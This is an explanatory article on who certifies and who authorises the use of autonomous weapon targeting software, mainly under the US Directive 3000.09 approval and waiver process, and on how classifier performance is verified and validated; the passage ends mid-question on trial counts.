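# Separating technical and operational authority over military weapon algorithms

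## What does it mean to separate technical from operational authority?

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Before armed forces use one, people have to judge whether its software performs as it should, and whether to use it in a particular place against a particular enemy and accept the risks. Separating technical from operational authority means giving these two judgements to different people who answer to different superiors. In the usual proposal, a civilian engineering body judges the software and military commanders decide whether to use the weapon. Most of the documented practice is American.

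### A drone that rams other drones

The Bumblebee V2 is a small four-rotor drone that destroys other drones by colliding with them. Fletcher (2026) reported in *US Army to debut FPV Bumblebee V2 drone interceptor next month* that a Pentagon counter-drone task force had signed a $5.2 million contract for it with Perennial Autonomy. Soldiers flew the earlier V1 into other drones by hand. A task force official told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that with V2's target recognition, the operator pushes a button for the final phase, and the drone locks on to the enemy aircraft and flies the attack itself.

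After a test event at Fort Benning in July 2026, operators and Army officials thought the Bumblebee drone's autonomous targeting software needed further development before production, according to Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* (2026). An operator told the defence publisher Janes that interceptions are easier at higher altitude because the software has more difficulty picking out a drone against trees than against blue sky. Janes also watched the interceptor fly close to its target and miss a handful of times before hitting it.

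Suppose that a unit wants to protect a fuel depot with a drone of this kind. By the time a soldier switches it on, people have decided, well or badly:

- what the software must recognise, at what range, against what background, and how often it may be wrong;
- whether the current software version meets those figures;
- whether the drone also works for ordinary soldiers against an enemy who is trying to defeat it;
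- whether the state can lawfully use the weapon at all;
- whether to buy it and issue it to units, given the budget and the deadline;
- whether the operators have had enough training;
- whether to use it at this depot tonight, in which airspace, and with or without a person choosing each target;
- whether to accept the chance that it hits a friendly drone or drops wreckage on somebody.

Whether a person chooses the specific targets also determines whether US policy classes a weapon as semi-autonomous or autonomous. The governing directive is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War.) The directive classes a weapon system as autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose its targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Weapons that operators can step in and stop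 still count as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a model of aircraft does not. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous when a soldier picks out the one target it will attack, and autonomous when a soldier sets it to attack anything of a given type that enters the sector.

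The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition, so other states may draw the line elsewhere. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2023 text of the American directive dropped the word "human" before "operator", though this changes little on paper because the directive defines an operator as a person.

Manufacturers now sell several degrees of autonomy in one product line. In Military Times' *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors* (2026), the president of Powerus, an American start-up, described three versions of its Guardian interceptor. A pilot flies the first by hand. The Guardian 2 launches towards a threat that radar has detected and leaves the final attack to a person, while the Guardian 3 completes the attack itself. Sometimes the degree of autonomy depends only on how the user runs the system.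 LB.ua's *Нідерландська Intelic випробувала ШІ-систему перехоплення дронів і впроваджує її в Україні* (2026) reports that a person made the launch decision when the Dutch company Intelic tested an interceptor in September 2026, but that the company's chief executive said the whole process could run autonomously. Tests in which a person makes that decision would not show how the system performs when it runs autonomously.

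### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished verification, which is checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that it meets the need it was built for in the conditions of use. Most people learn the difference as a slogan, in which verification is checking whether "we are building the product right" and validation is checking whether "we are building the right product." *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) credits both phrases to a 1984 publication by Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the American contractor TRW. The pairing remains standard, and *Developing a Unified Verification and Validation Activity Standard at JPL* (2026), on practice at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, treats it as well established.

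Verification depends on the specification. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, warned that without a good one testing is impossible, "because there is nothing to test against". One of his examples of an untestable requirement is that a system give a "real-time response" to queries. A tester can instead check whether the system answers a given type of query within two seconds. Similarly, nobody can verify that an interceptor "reliably recognises hostile drones". A testable specification would state the required hit rate against a given type of drone, at a given range, with trees behind it. Even then a pass may mean little. Collofello (1988), in *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation*, wrote that no claim of correctness holds unless the specification reflects exactly what the users expect.

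Validation is less distinct from verification than the slogan suggests, both in formal definitions and in practice. UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of course slides, repeats the slogan but takes its formal definitions from a 1984 article by Boehm, where validation means evaluating finished software for compliance with its requirements. That is hard to distinguish from verification. Armstrong (2011), in *Validation*, a talk to systems engineers, described a similar drift in working practice. When he asked students to name validation risks, they mostly named risks of failing to meet the technical specification, and few thought of a different environment or of the people using the product. Organisations under appraisal told him, "We don't do validation, the customer does".

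One reason for the drift is that validation requires someone to judge how well a system serves a real need. Easterbrook (2010), in *The difference between verification and validation*, which reprints guidance he drafted for NASA in the 1990s, for this reason called verification relatively objective and validation "extremely subjective". According to *Verification and Validation Issues in Systems of Systems* (2013), people usually cannot express the true need in firm, verifiable requirements. Easterbrook advised practitioners to forget the distinction and think of a toolbox of techniques, which may suit a software team but is less helpful for deciding who should sign off on what.

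In *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation*, Kannan and Salado (2025) also find the slogan intuitive but too loose to reason with, and they draw a more useful distinction. In their account, verification gathers information about a system, and validation gathers information about how that system operates together with other systems. For a weapon, those other systems include the soldiers who use it and an enemy trying to make it fail. Kannan and Salado also distinguish the need as written from the need people actually have, and they treat success in the field as the ultimate test of whether the actual need is met.

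### Three questions instead of two

Even a thorough validation leaves out what the commander at the fuel depot has to settle. It can show that a weapon works in the kind of conditions people expect to meet. It cannot show that using the weapon tonight is wise. A weapon therefore raises three questions:

1. Does it meet its specification?
2. Does it work in realistic use?
3. Should it be used in this mission?

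Engineers can determine whether the interceptor meets its specification, provided that the specification is testable. If the specification required only that the interceptor recognize targets against open sky, it could pass every test, without any mistake by the engineers, and still be a poor weapon for a depot surrounded by woods.

Testers and users both have to help judge whether an algorithm works in realistic use. Testers know how to design a trial and what conclusions its results can support, while users know how tired soldiers handle equipment and how the enemy has been flying lately. For the Bumblebee trials that AFCEA described, the organisers deliberately chose young soldiers with very little counter-drone training. An Army officer told Janes that the recognition software had improved partly because of soldiers' feedback.

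The decision whether to use the weapon in a particular mission belongs to the commander, because it depends on facts that testing cannot provide. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine a déjà testé au combat ses premiers drones capables de traquer* describes a Ukrainian interceptor that automates about 95 per cent of an engagement after a person has picked the target, and warns that civil aircraft, friendly drones and decoys in the same airspace could complicate its work. An engineer can estimate how often such a system confuses one aircraft with another, but only the command post is likely to know that a medical helicopter is due at nine. The commander also has to weigh the alternatives. Using a mediocre interceptor may be justified if the next drone will otherwise hit a barracks, while a busy airport nearby may be reason enough not to use even an excellent one.

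The three questions overlap, and much of the later argument comes from that overlap. A US Department of Defense directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. To count unintended engagements, a tester must therefore know what a commander would have intended. Under the same directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging anything. Measurement cannot determine what level is acceptable, so somebody has to choose it, usually before testing starts.

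### Who takes part

| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| Technical authority | Sets technical standards and judges whether a system meets them, apart from those who pay for it or use it |
| Programme authority | Controls the weapon programme's money, schedule and contracts |
| Developmental testers | Test the system against its specification during development |
| Operational testers | Test it with typical users in realistic conditions |
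| Lawyers | Examine whether the state can lawfully use a new weapon, and advise commanders on particular uses |
| Operational authority | The military chain of command, which decides whether, where and how to use the weapon |
| Operators | Activate the weapon, supervise it and, where the design allows, stop it |

"Technical authority" is an established term in the US Navy. *Application of Technical Authority Across Industry* (Seime, 2024), a briefing from one of the Navy's engineering commands, presents it as an independent check on a programme. But the briefing also lists as a challenge that the programme manager "has the final say" because they control the money. The strongest pressure on an engineer's judgement may so come from the programme office, which is on neither side of a split between engineers and commanders. Engineers who are independent of the commander are still not very independent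 if they rely on the programme manager for funding and promotion. Seime therefore recommends a reporting line that preferably bypasses the programme manager.

A civilian post does not guarantee independence either, since civilians can also run programmes. One organisation may hold several of the roles in the table. Under the American directive, for example, the military services design autonomous weapons, test them and certify that operators have had the right training.

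### Advice, concurrence, veto and command

To say that a technical authority "has a role" in a decision is to leave open how much power it holds.

A decision-maker is free to reject an adviser's opinion, though a written warning can be awkward to reject. The US Department of Defense's working group on autonomous weapons advises senior officials in this way and approves nothing itself. Concurrence is stronger because the decision-maker must get another person's agreement before going ahead. If that person refuses, the two normally take their dispute to a common superior, who may overrule either of them. A veto blocks the action unless its holder relents or a specified higher official overrides it. The US directive requires three senior officials to each approve certain autonomous weapons, so any one of them can block a weapon, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive the requirement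 in urgent cases.

A veto can be a routine check. Boehm reported that on TRW's software projects, an independent test team refused to accept code until it had run through every branch and executable statement, passed a list of functional tests and met the project's programming standards. Everyone knew these conditions in advance, so there was little to argue about.

Command is the power to order an action. An engineer with a veto can keep an interceptor on the ground but cannot order its launch. Most schemes for splitting authority rely on this difference, letting the technical side block actions that only the operational side can order.

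That leaves open whether a commander may go beyond the certified conditions, meaning the targets, terrain, weather, countermeasures and software version for which the test evidence holds. A commander who sends the interceptor over woodland after tests against open sky takes a risk if the certificate is advice, but breaks a rule if it carries a veto. American combatant commanders, who run operations in a region or field, must use these weapons in ways consistent with their testing and certification, so for them going beyond the certified conditions is closer to breaking a rule than to taking a risk.

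### The basic case for and against a split

The main argument for separating the two is that it protects technical judgment from schedule pressure. In April 2026 the US Army Secretary told lawmakers that the Army had bought 13,000 Merops interceptors within about eight days of the start of the conflict with Iran (*Army Deploys Ukraine-Tested Merops Interceptor at Scale to Counter Iranian Shahed Drones*, Inside Unmanned Systems, 2026). People buying at that speed have strong reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably, and an engineer who reports to someone else has less. Another argument is expertise, since few commanders have the training to evaluate the error rates of recognition software. A separate technical signature also records what people knew about the weapon before anyone accepted the risk.

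Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, add a political argument from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring a risk, and that others must decide how much of it society will bear. Khlaaf and Myers West use this argument against AI companies that set their own risk thresholds, but it would apply equally to a technical authority that tried to decide what risk is acceptable. The argument does not clearly support leaving that decision to commanders either, because Starr thought that military organisations, like autocratic governments, give too little weight to harm to individuals.

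Critics of a split can say that it blurs responsibility. After a bad strike, the commander can blame the certificate, and the engineer can blame the commander's choice of target area. A split also adds delay. The officer who spoke to Janes saw significant improvements in the Bumblebee's recognition between the first week of work and the ninth, so a certificate from the first week would have described software that soldiers were no longer using. The most fundamental objection is that nobody can fully separate the two kinds of judgement. The tolerable rate of misidentification against trees is part of the technical standard, but it also affects where commanders may fight, so whoever sets it is in effect making both kinds of decision.

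## Who approves an autonomous weapon in the United States?

A military service that wants an autonomous weapon often needs three senior officials to approve it twice, once before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. This rule comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which dates from 2012 and took its present form in January 2023. The two reviews are the directive's main addition to the usual checks on weapons. As War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, has pointed out, the directive does not require a person to approve every attack, though people often say it does.

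In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No new version was public by 6 December, so the 2023 text is still the published rule.

### Which weapons need senior review

Take a small loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack and then dives on it. A soldier launches this one towards enemy-held country to destroy any rocket launcher it recognises. The soldier has chosen a type of target and not a particular launcher, so the weapon counts as autonomous. It could still skip senior review if it belonged to one of four exempt classes:

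- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, used against equipment and not people, to defend a staffed installation or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers;
- supervised weapons, again used only against equipment, that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations;
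- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jammers.

The loitering munition fits none of these exemptions, because it searches for targets to attack. The interceptor at the fuel depot probably fits the second, as long as people work at the depot and a soldier can call the drone off. The same interceptor would lose its exemption if a unit sent it forward to hunt enemy drones over the front. Since the exemptions depend on intended use, the same recognition software can need three signatures in one job and none in another, even if it makes the same mistakes in both. This makes some sense, because people have a better chance of preventing an accident when a supervised weapon protects a known place, but the exemption is based on those circumstances and not on how good the algorithm is.

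The directive is loose about who decides whether a weapon is exempt. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must ensure that the department's acquisition rules require a written record of the decision, before formal development and again before fielding. A service that is unsure may ask the department's working group on autonomous weapons for advice, but the directive does not require any outside official to countersign the decision.

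Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and the ordinary approvals for military equipment. In autumn 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to speed up those approvals for counter-drone weapons like the depot's interceptor. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 28 September memorandum that directed reviewing officials to treat delays in counter-drone requests as operational risks. The memorandum also made a counter-drone task force the repository for common hazard assessments, which could spare reviewers from repeating each other's work. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a version dated 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. An engineer who held the interceptor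 back for another week of trials against woodland might therefore trigger a report to the task force, which is responsible for getting such weapons into use.

### The two reviews

The loitering munition's sponsor, say the Army, sends its request to the office of the under secretary of defence for policy. Formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B for the largest programmes. Other programmes start it after a preliminary design review, once engineers have matured the technology and reduced its main risks. The Army has no finished weapon by then, so the reviewers mostly judge a design and a set of plans.

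Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon: the under secretary for policy, a civilian who leads on defence policy; the under secretary for research and engineering, a civilian who oversees technology development and developmental testing; and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. When the weapon is ready for fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, whose office oversees the buying and upkeep of weapons, replaces the under secretary for research and engineering as the third approver. Each group must verify seven items.

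| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the system, doctrine and training allow this, along with careful and lawful use |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon finishes within the intended time and area, or else breaks off or asks an operator | No separate item |
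| Risk to non-targets | The design and the concept for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
| Failures and tampering | The design addresses them and minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests assess performance under such conditions and have shown that the system can be reprogrammed quickly |
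| Training | No separate item | Operators and commanders have what they need to understand the weapon's abilities and limits |
| Controls | No separate item | Trained operators can readily understand them, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
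| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Only the first review has separate items on limits on an attack and risks to non-targets, and at that stage there are few test results to check them against. The directive does require testing to cover the time and area of an attack, but when senior reviewers assess a weapon for fielding, they consider these limits and risks only under broader items on performance, human judgement and law.

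The testing requirement at fielding is also less demanding than it first appears, because the directive sets no error rate against which reviewers can compare the results. They verify that tests assess the weapon's performance and reliability in proportion to the harm it could do. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later, so in approving the loitering munition they would be approving software that they expect to change. The Army must go through both reviews again if the munition's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures come to differ substantially from what was approved, though the directive does not define "substantially".

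There is some evidence that the items on AI principles and monitoring are hard to meet in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The auditors questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, which grew out of its ethical principles. Three did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor the system after deployment. As of February, the office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, senior reviewers rely on project staff for their facts, and some of these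 staff could not have told them whether monitoring was planned.

Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the military acquired it. The Army could therefore use the loitering munition in tests, exercises and experiments without the second approval, but it would need that approval before sending the weapon to war, even as a prototype.

### The waiver

When the military need is urgent, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defence, the department's second-in-command, for a waiver. The waiver covers only the senior review. The directive's separate rules on testing, legal review and use by commanders still apply. The Army would therefore still have to test a loitering munition that received a waiver, but three senior officials would not have to examine it jointly.

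Congress has since required the secretary of defence, through the defence act for fiscal year 2026, to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the provision in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must include the reasons for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. The duty also covers any successor directive, so the department could not avoid it by reissuing 3000.09 under another number.

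The public knows very little about how the reviews turn out, because outsiders can read the checklist but have no completed review to compare it with. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming about the reviews.

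### Separate duties and a joint decision

The directive assigns many duties to officials who sign neither approval. Sorting the main duties by type of authority shows how much of the work the directive already divides.

| Duty | Who holds it | Type of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Oversee standards for developmental testing, safety certification and reliability | Under secretary for research and engineering | Technical |
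| Oversee standards for operational testing, and judge whether weapons under the office's oversight have met them | Director of operational test and evaluation | Technical |
| Issue guidance on testing AI | Chief digital and AI officer | Technical |
| Design, build and test the weapon, and certify that operators have had training | Military service | Mostly programme |
| Join in approving fielding | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Programme |
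| Join in both approvals and oversee policy | Under secretary for policy | None of the three |
| Join in both approvals and bring military judgement to them | Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Operational advice, without command |
| Use the weapon within its design, testing, certification and approval | Combatant commanders | Operational |
| Waive the senior review | Deputy secretary of defence | Above all three |

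The sharpest division is between the officials who approve a weapon and the commanders who use it. A combatant commander may not decide alone that a weapon is fit for a new kind of job. The commander would need senior approval, which the defensive version never had, to send the depot's interceptor hunting over the front or to modify it for that purpose. Commanders still decide whether, where and when to use an approved weapon within the limits of its approval. The vice chairman has no part in that decision because US law gives the vice chairman no command over forces.

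The directive makes all three reviewers responsible for all seven items, instead of dividing the technical and operational ones between them. The under secretary for policy therefore has to verify that the loitering munition can be reprogrammed quickly, and the head of research has to verify that soldiers can exercise judgement over it. Joint review suits some items. Whether the munition's design and concept of use account for risks to non-targets depends partly on the recognition software and partly on where the Army means to fly it, so neither an engineer nor an officer could answer alone. The drawback is that no reviewer approves the algorithm separately. Although commanders must stay within a weapon's "certification", the directive does not name an official who certifies that the targeting software meets its specification.

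It is also odd that the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees the technical standards, signs when there is only a design but not when there are test results. A reorganisation probably explains this. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), a single under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics signed at both points. The department later split that office in two, and the 2023 directive gave each half one of the signatures. An acquisition official is a reasonable person to ask whether the Army can produce and maintain the munition, but this arrangement leaves out the technical official's signature just when the test evidence becomes available.

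The director of operational test and evaluation does not sign either. At fielding, this office and the research office can advise the reviewers through the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 directive created to support them. The group also includes people from the policy and acquisition offices, the general counsel's office, the office of the chief digital and AI officer, and the staff and legal counsel of the Joint Chiefs. The under secretary for policy picks the chair. Members must be federal employees or active-duty troops, which excludes contractors, and the services that sponsor the weapons have no seats of their own. Technical specialists in the group can warn the reviewers that the munition's tests were poor, but under the directive they cannot stop its fielding.

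### "Sufficient confidence" and acceptable failure

The 2012 directive stated that testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that autonomous weapons function as anticipated against an adaptive enemy. The 2023 version replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence".

Taken literally, the older wording set a standard nobody could meet. The directive counts any loss of intended function or inability to perform as designed as a failure, and the causes it lists include human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. No test programme can rule out failures in situations nobody has anticipated. The phrase "sufficient confidence" reflects the fact that officials approve weapons on incomplete evidence. It also allows the standard to vary with the stakes, since testing plans must be adequate for the harm an unintended engagement could do. Reviewers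 should want stronger evidence for a munition with a large warhead that searches for targets near a town than for a small interceptor used over empty fields.

The new wording does not specify whose confidence has to be sufficient. For weapons that the director of operational test and evaluation oversees, the director's office judges whether the testing has been rigorous enough. Each service tests the weapons it builds, and for those outside the director's oversight, the senior reviewers may depend largely on the service's own evidence.

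The definition of failure also allows unintended engagements up to an "acceptable" level, because a more cautious weapon misses more of its intended targets. Suppose that engineers can make the munition's recognition software more or less cautious. On a test range with 100 launchers and 100 civilian lorries, the cautious setting attacks 60 launchers and one lorry, while the bolder setting attacks 90 launchers and five lorries. The cautious setting is safer for lorry drivers, but it leaves 30 more launchers able to fire. Either setting could be lawful or unlawful, depending on where the Army uses the munition and what it could use instead. The directive gives no number for an acceptable level. The research office oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but that task falls well short of setting a threshold for a particular munition.

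### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, requires Directive 3000.09 to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, to keep up with AI. The revised directive must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and be consistent with the memorandum's general policy.

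That policy can support quite different directives. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for adopting only AI that is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with testing, verification and validation to back this up. The memorandum leaves the department to decide whether two rounds of senior review are an unnecessary barrier or part of that assurance. Its definition of robustness could make testing more demanding, because it includes maintaining performance outside intended operating conditions. If the department wrote that definition into 3000.09, testers would have to find out how the loitering munition behaves in places where nobody plans to use it, which is useful to know because it may end up being used there anyway.

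The wording on the chain of command is harder to interpret. Elsewhere the memorandum addresses the risk that AI suppliers might switch off or alter systems troops depend on, so the phrase may have been aimed at suppliers. But a drafter could also cite it against a government engineering body that had the power to forbid a commander from using a weapon.

In mid-August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 text unchanged. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, so some guidance that applies to autonomous weapons may be secret.

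Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the pace. In a letter of 12 June obtained by DefenseScoop, he argued that an update that weakened safeguards and disrupted the reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, and that a host country might respond by withdrawing access to bases or airspace. This would give enemies a reason to manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing such incidents. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. Gallego described the existing procedures as rigorous. They may be, but because the department does not discuss completed reviews, it is difficult to confirm this or to show that the reviews cause needless delay.

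Other proposals concern which systems the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours tightening the existing definitions and notes that the military fields some weapons that can act autonomously as semi-autonomous ones, with only policy restricting them to that mode. This matters for approval because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the department intends to use them. A service could avoid senior review of the loitering munition without changing its software if it described the weapon as semi-autonomous, told soldiers to pick each launcher themselves, and did not intend to use the autonomous mode.

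*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when and what to strike. Directive 3000.09 does not currently apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so targeting software that is separate from any weapon can fall outside it. The proposal would have algorithms approved on their own, as a separate technical certificate would require. It would also give three very busy officials many more systems to review, most of them updated often.

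Military doctrine has been moving towards the kind of system that CSIS describes. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, reports that the joint targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be current practice, but Directive 3000.09 does not require it. Human Rights Watch had called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security problems of autonomous weapons. Critics who hold that view would not think it enough to keep the present reviews.

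### A new office around the old rules

While the update to the directive was pending, Hegseth used a memorandum of 29 June, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), to put one official in charge of most smaller drones, uncrewed vehicles and vessels, counter-drone systems and the software that gives them autonomy. The memorandum leaves out the largest existing programmes. The new manager would very probably be responsible for the loitering munition.

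The manager directs budgets, runs acquisition and decides when a system is ready for mass production. Under "technical authority", the manager also sets technical and safety certification standards. The manager oversees operational testing and may halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. Hegseth has therefore largely merged technical and programme authority for this portfolio. Operational authority remains separate, because the manager has no authority over how forces are employed in operations.

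The memorandum does not mention 3000.09 or remove the approvals it requires, so the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment and the vice chairman would formally still have to approve the munition before fielding. But the manager reports directly to the deputy secretary of defence, the one official who can waive that approval. A manager whose programme was late would therefore have regular access to the person who could exempt it from review. The under secretary for policy remains the lead on policy, but has to coordinate anything related to unmanned systems with the manager, which would presumably include a new version of 3000.09.

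Hegseth also wants a new combatant command for autonomous warfare, which would bring weapons buying and military operations closer together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memorandum of 30 November plans for the command to begin work by 1 October 2027 with "service-like" powers over acquisition. If Congress does not legislate, the planners expect the secretary to delegate whatever powers are available. A Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with its own operational test authority but more limited acquisition powers, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Under that bill, the command that wanted to use the loitering munition could also test whether it works, and the senior review would be one of the few points at which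 officials outside the command had to agree.

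## What can a technical certificate prove about a weapon algorithm?

A technical certificate for a weapon that recognises its own targets can support a claim about how often the software errs under the tested conditions, but it cannot prove that the software will identify the next object correctly. One reason, which applies to any machine that seldom fails, is that a low error rate does not rule out an error in a particular case. Another is that such software has often learned its task from examples, and nobody has written down the rule it follows.

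### Software without a written rule

An engineer who programs a missile's arming logic can start from a written rule, for example that the warhead must not arm within 500 metres of the launcher, and a tester can check the code against that rule. Developers instead train the recognition software of a launcher-hunting munition. They show a program thousands of labelled pictures of launchers and other things, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, or parameters, to reduce its errors. The result is a learned classifier, a program that sorts what a sensor picks up into categories. A tester would not find a definition of a launcher by reading the parameters. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of them, and they generally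 have no straightforward interpretation.

The buyer can still specify results, such as detecting 95 per cent of launchers of a given type at two kilometres in daylight. But testers lack a full test oracle, the software engineer's term for a statement of the correct output for any given input. A person can label one photograph, but nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that shows a launcher, which is why developers train a classifier instead of programming the rule directly. Testers can therefore verify the classifier's answers only on labelled examples, and have to infer whether its other answers will be correct.

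Inferring performance between tested conditions is riskier for learned models than for most machines. A bridge that carries 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will carry 15. The Department of Defense warns test teams not to expect such smooth behaviour from learned models, because small changes in the input, even ones people cannot see, can produce very different outputs. For example, a classifier that recognises a launcher at 1,000 metres and at 1,200 metres may miss it at 1,100.

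A requirement that software "detects targets as well as humans" does not solve the problem, because it leaves open whether the software must match the best observer or the average one, and whether it must do so in typical cases or in the worst ones.

Many autonomous weapons do not raise this difficulty. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, found that existing autonomous weapons generally used simple, rule-based software. Some loitering weapons, for example, attack radars whose radio signals match a pre-programmed one. Engineers can test such software with ordinary methods.

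Other kinds of AI are harder to certify than image classifiers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, focuses on systems that learn from labelled examples. It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, until test procedures for them mature. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives developmental testers separate guidance on autonomous systems.

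### What testers measure

Since testers cannot check a classifier against a rule, they run it on labelled examples and count its errors. For the launcher-hunting munition, the main measures would be:

- **detection rate**, also called recall: the share of real launchers that the software recognises;
- **false alarm rate**: the share of other objects that it wrongly labels as launchers;
- **precision**: the share of its alarms that are right;
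- **calibration**: whether its confidence scores match the facts, so that nine in ten of the objects it scores as 90 per cent likely to be launchers really are launchers;
- **robustness**: how well these figures hold up in rain or dust, or when the enemy uses decoys.

A single summary figure can hide which errors an algorithm makes. The Department of Defense gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999 per cent accurate but useless. A popular alternative, the F1 score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A munition that finds 90 per cent of launchers but is right in only 60 per cent of its attacks has an F1 score of 0.72. So does one that finds 60 per cent of launchers and is right in 90 per cent of its attacks. Few commanders would regard the two as equivalent, because 40 per cent of the first munition's attacks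 would be on the wrong target, such as a lorry, compared with 10 per cent of the second's.

The choice of examples matters as much as the choice of measure. Developers who see the test examples can tune the software to them, deliberately or not. Department of Defense policy therefore requires testers to use an independent test set that shares no examples with the development data, and to withhold it from the developers. The test set must represent realistic operations and include examples unlike those in training.

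Validation results can mislead even when developers tune a weapon honestly. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that developers train on many landscapes but validate only in temperate Europe. As the developers keep adjusting it to do well there, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical scenes.

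One way to test without an oracle is metamorphic testing, in which testers change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, they might add haze to a picture or flip it left to right, then check that the label stays the same. This can expose a fragile classifier without anyone labelling new pictures, but a classifier that consistently mislabels a certain lorry as a launcher would pass.

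*Benchmark II*, Afina and Mannsperger's 2026 report on a conference held by the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes three kinds of testing that need different expertise. Reliability testing checks whether a system performs as claimed, robustness testing checks how it handles inputs unlike its training data, and security testing checks how well it withstands deliberate attack. A certificate based on reliability tests alone would not show how the system handles unfamiliar inputs or attacks, which are common in war.

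### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the interceptor at the fuel depot may attack a friendly aircraft in at most 1 in 10,000 engagements. If it never attacks one in testing, how many trials do testers need before they can sign the certificate?

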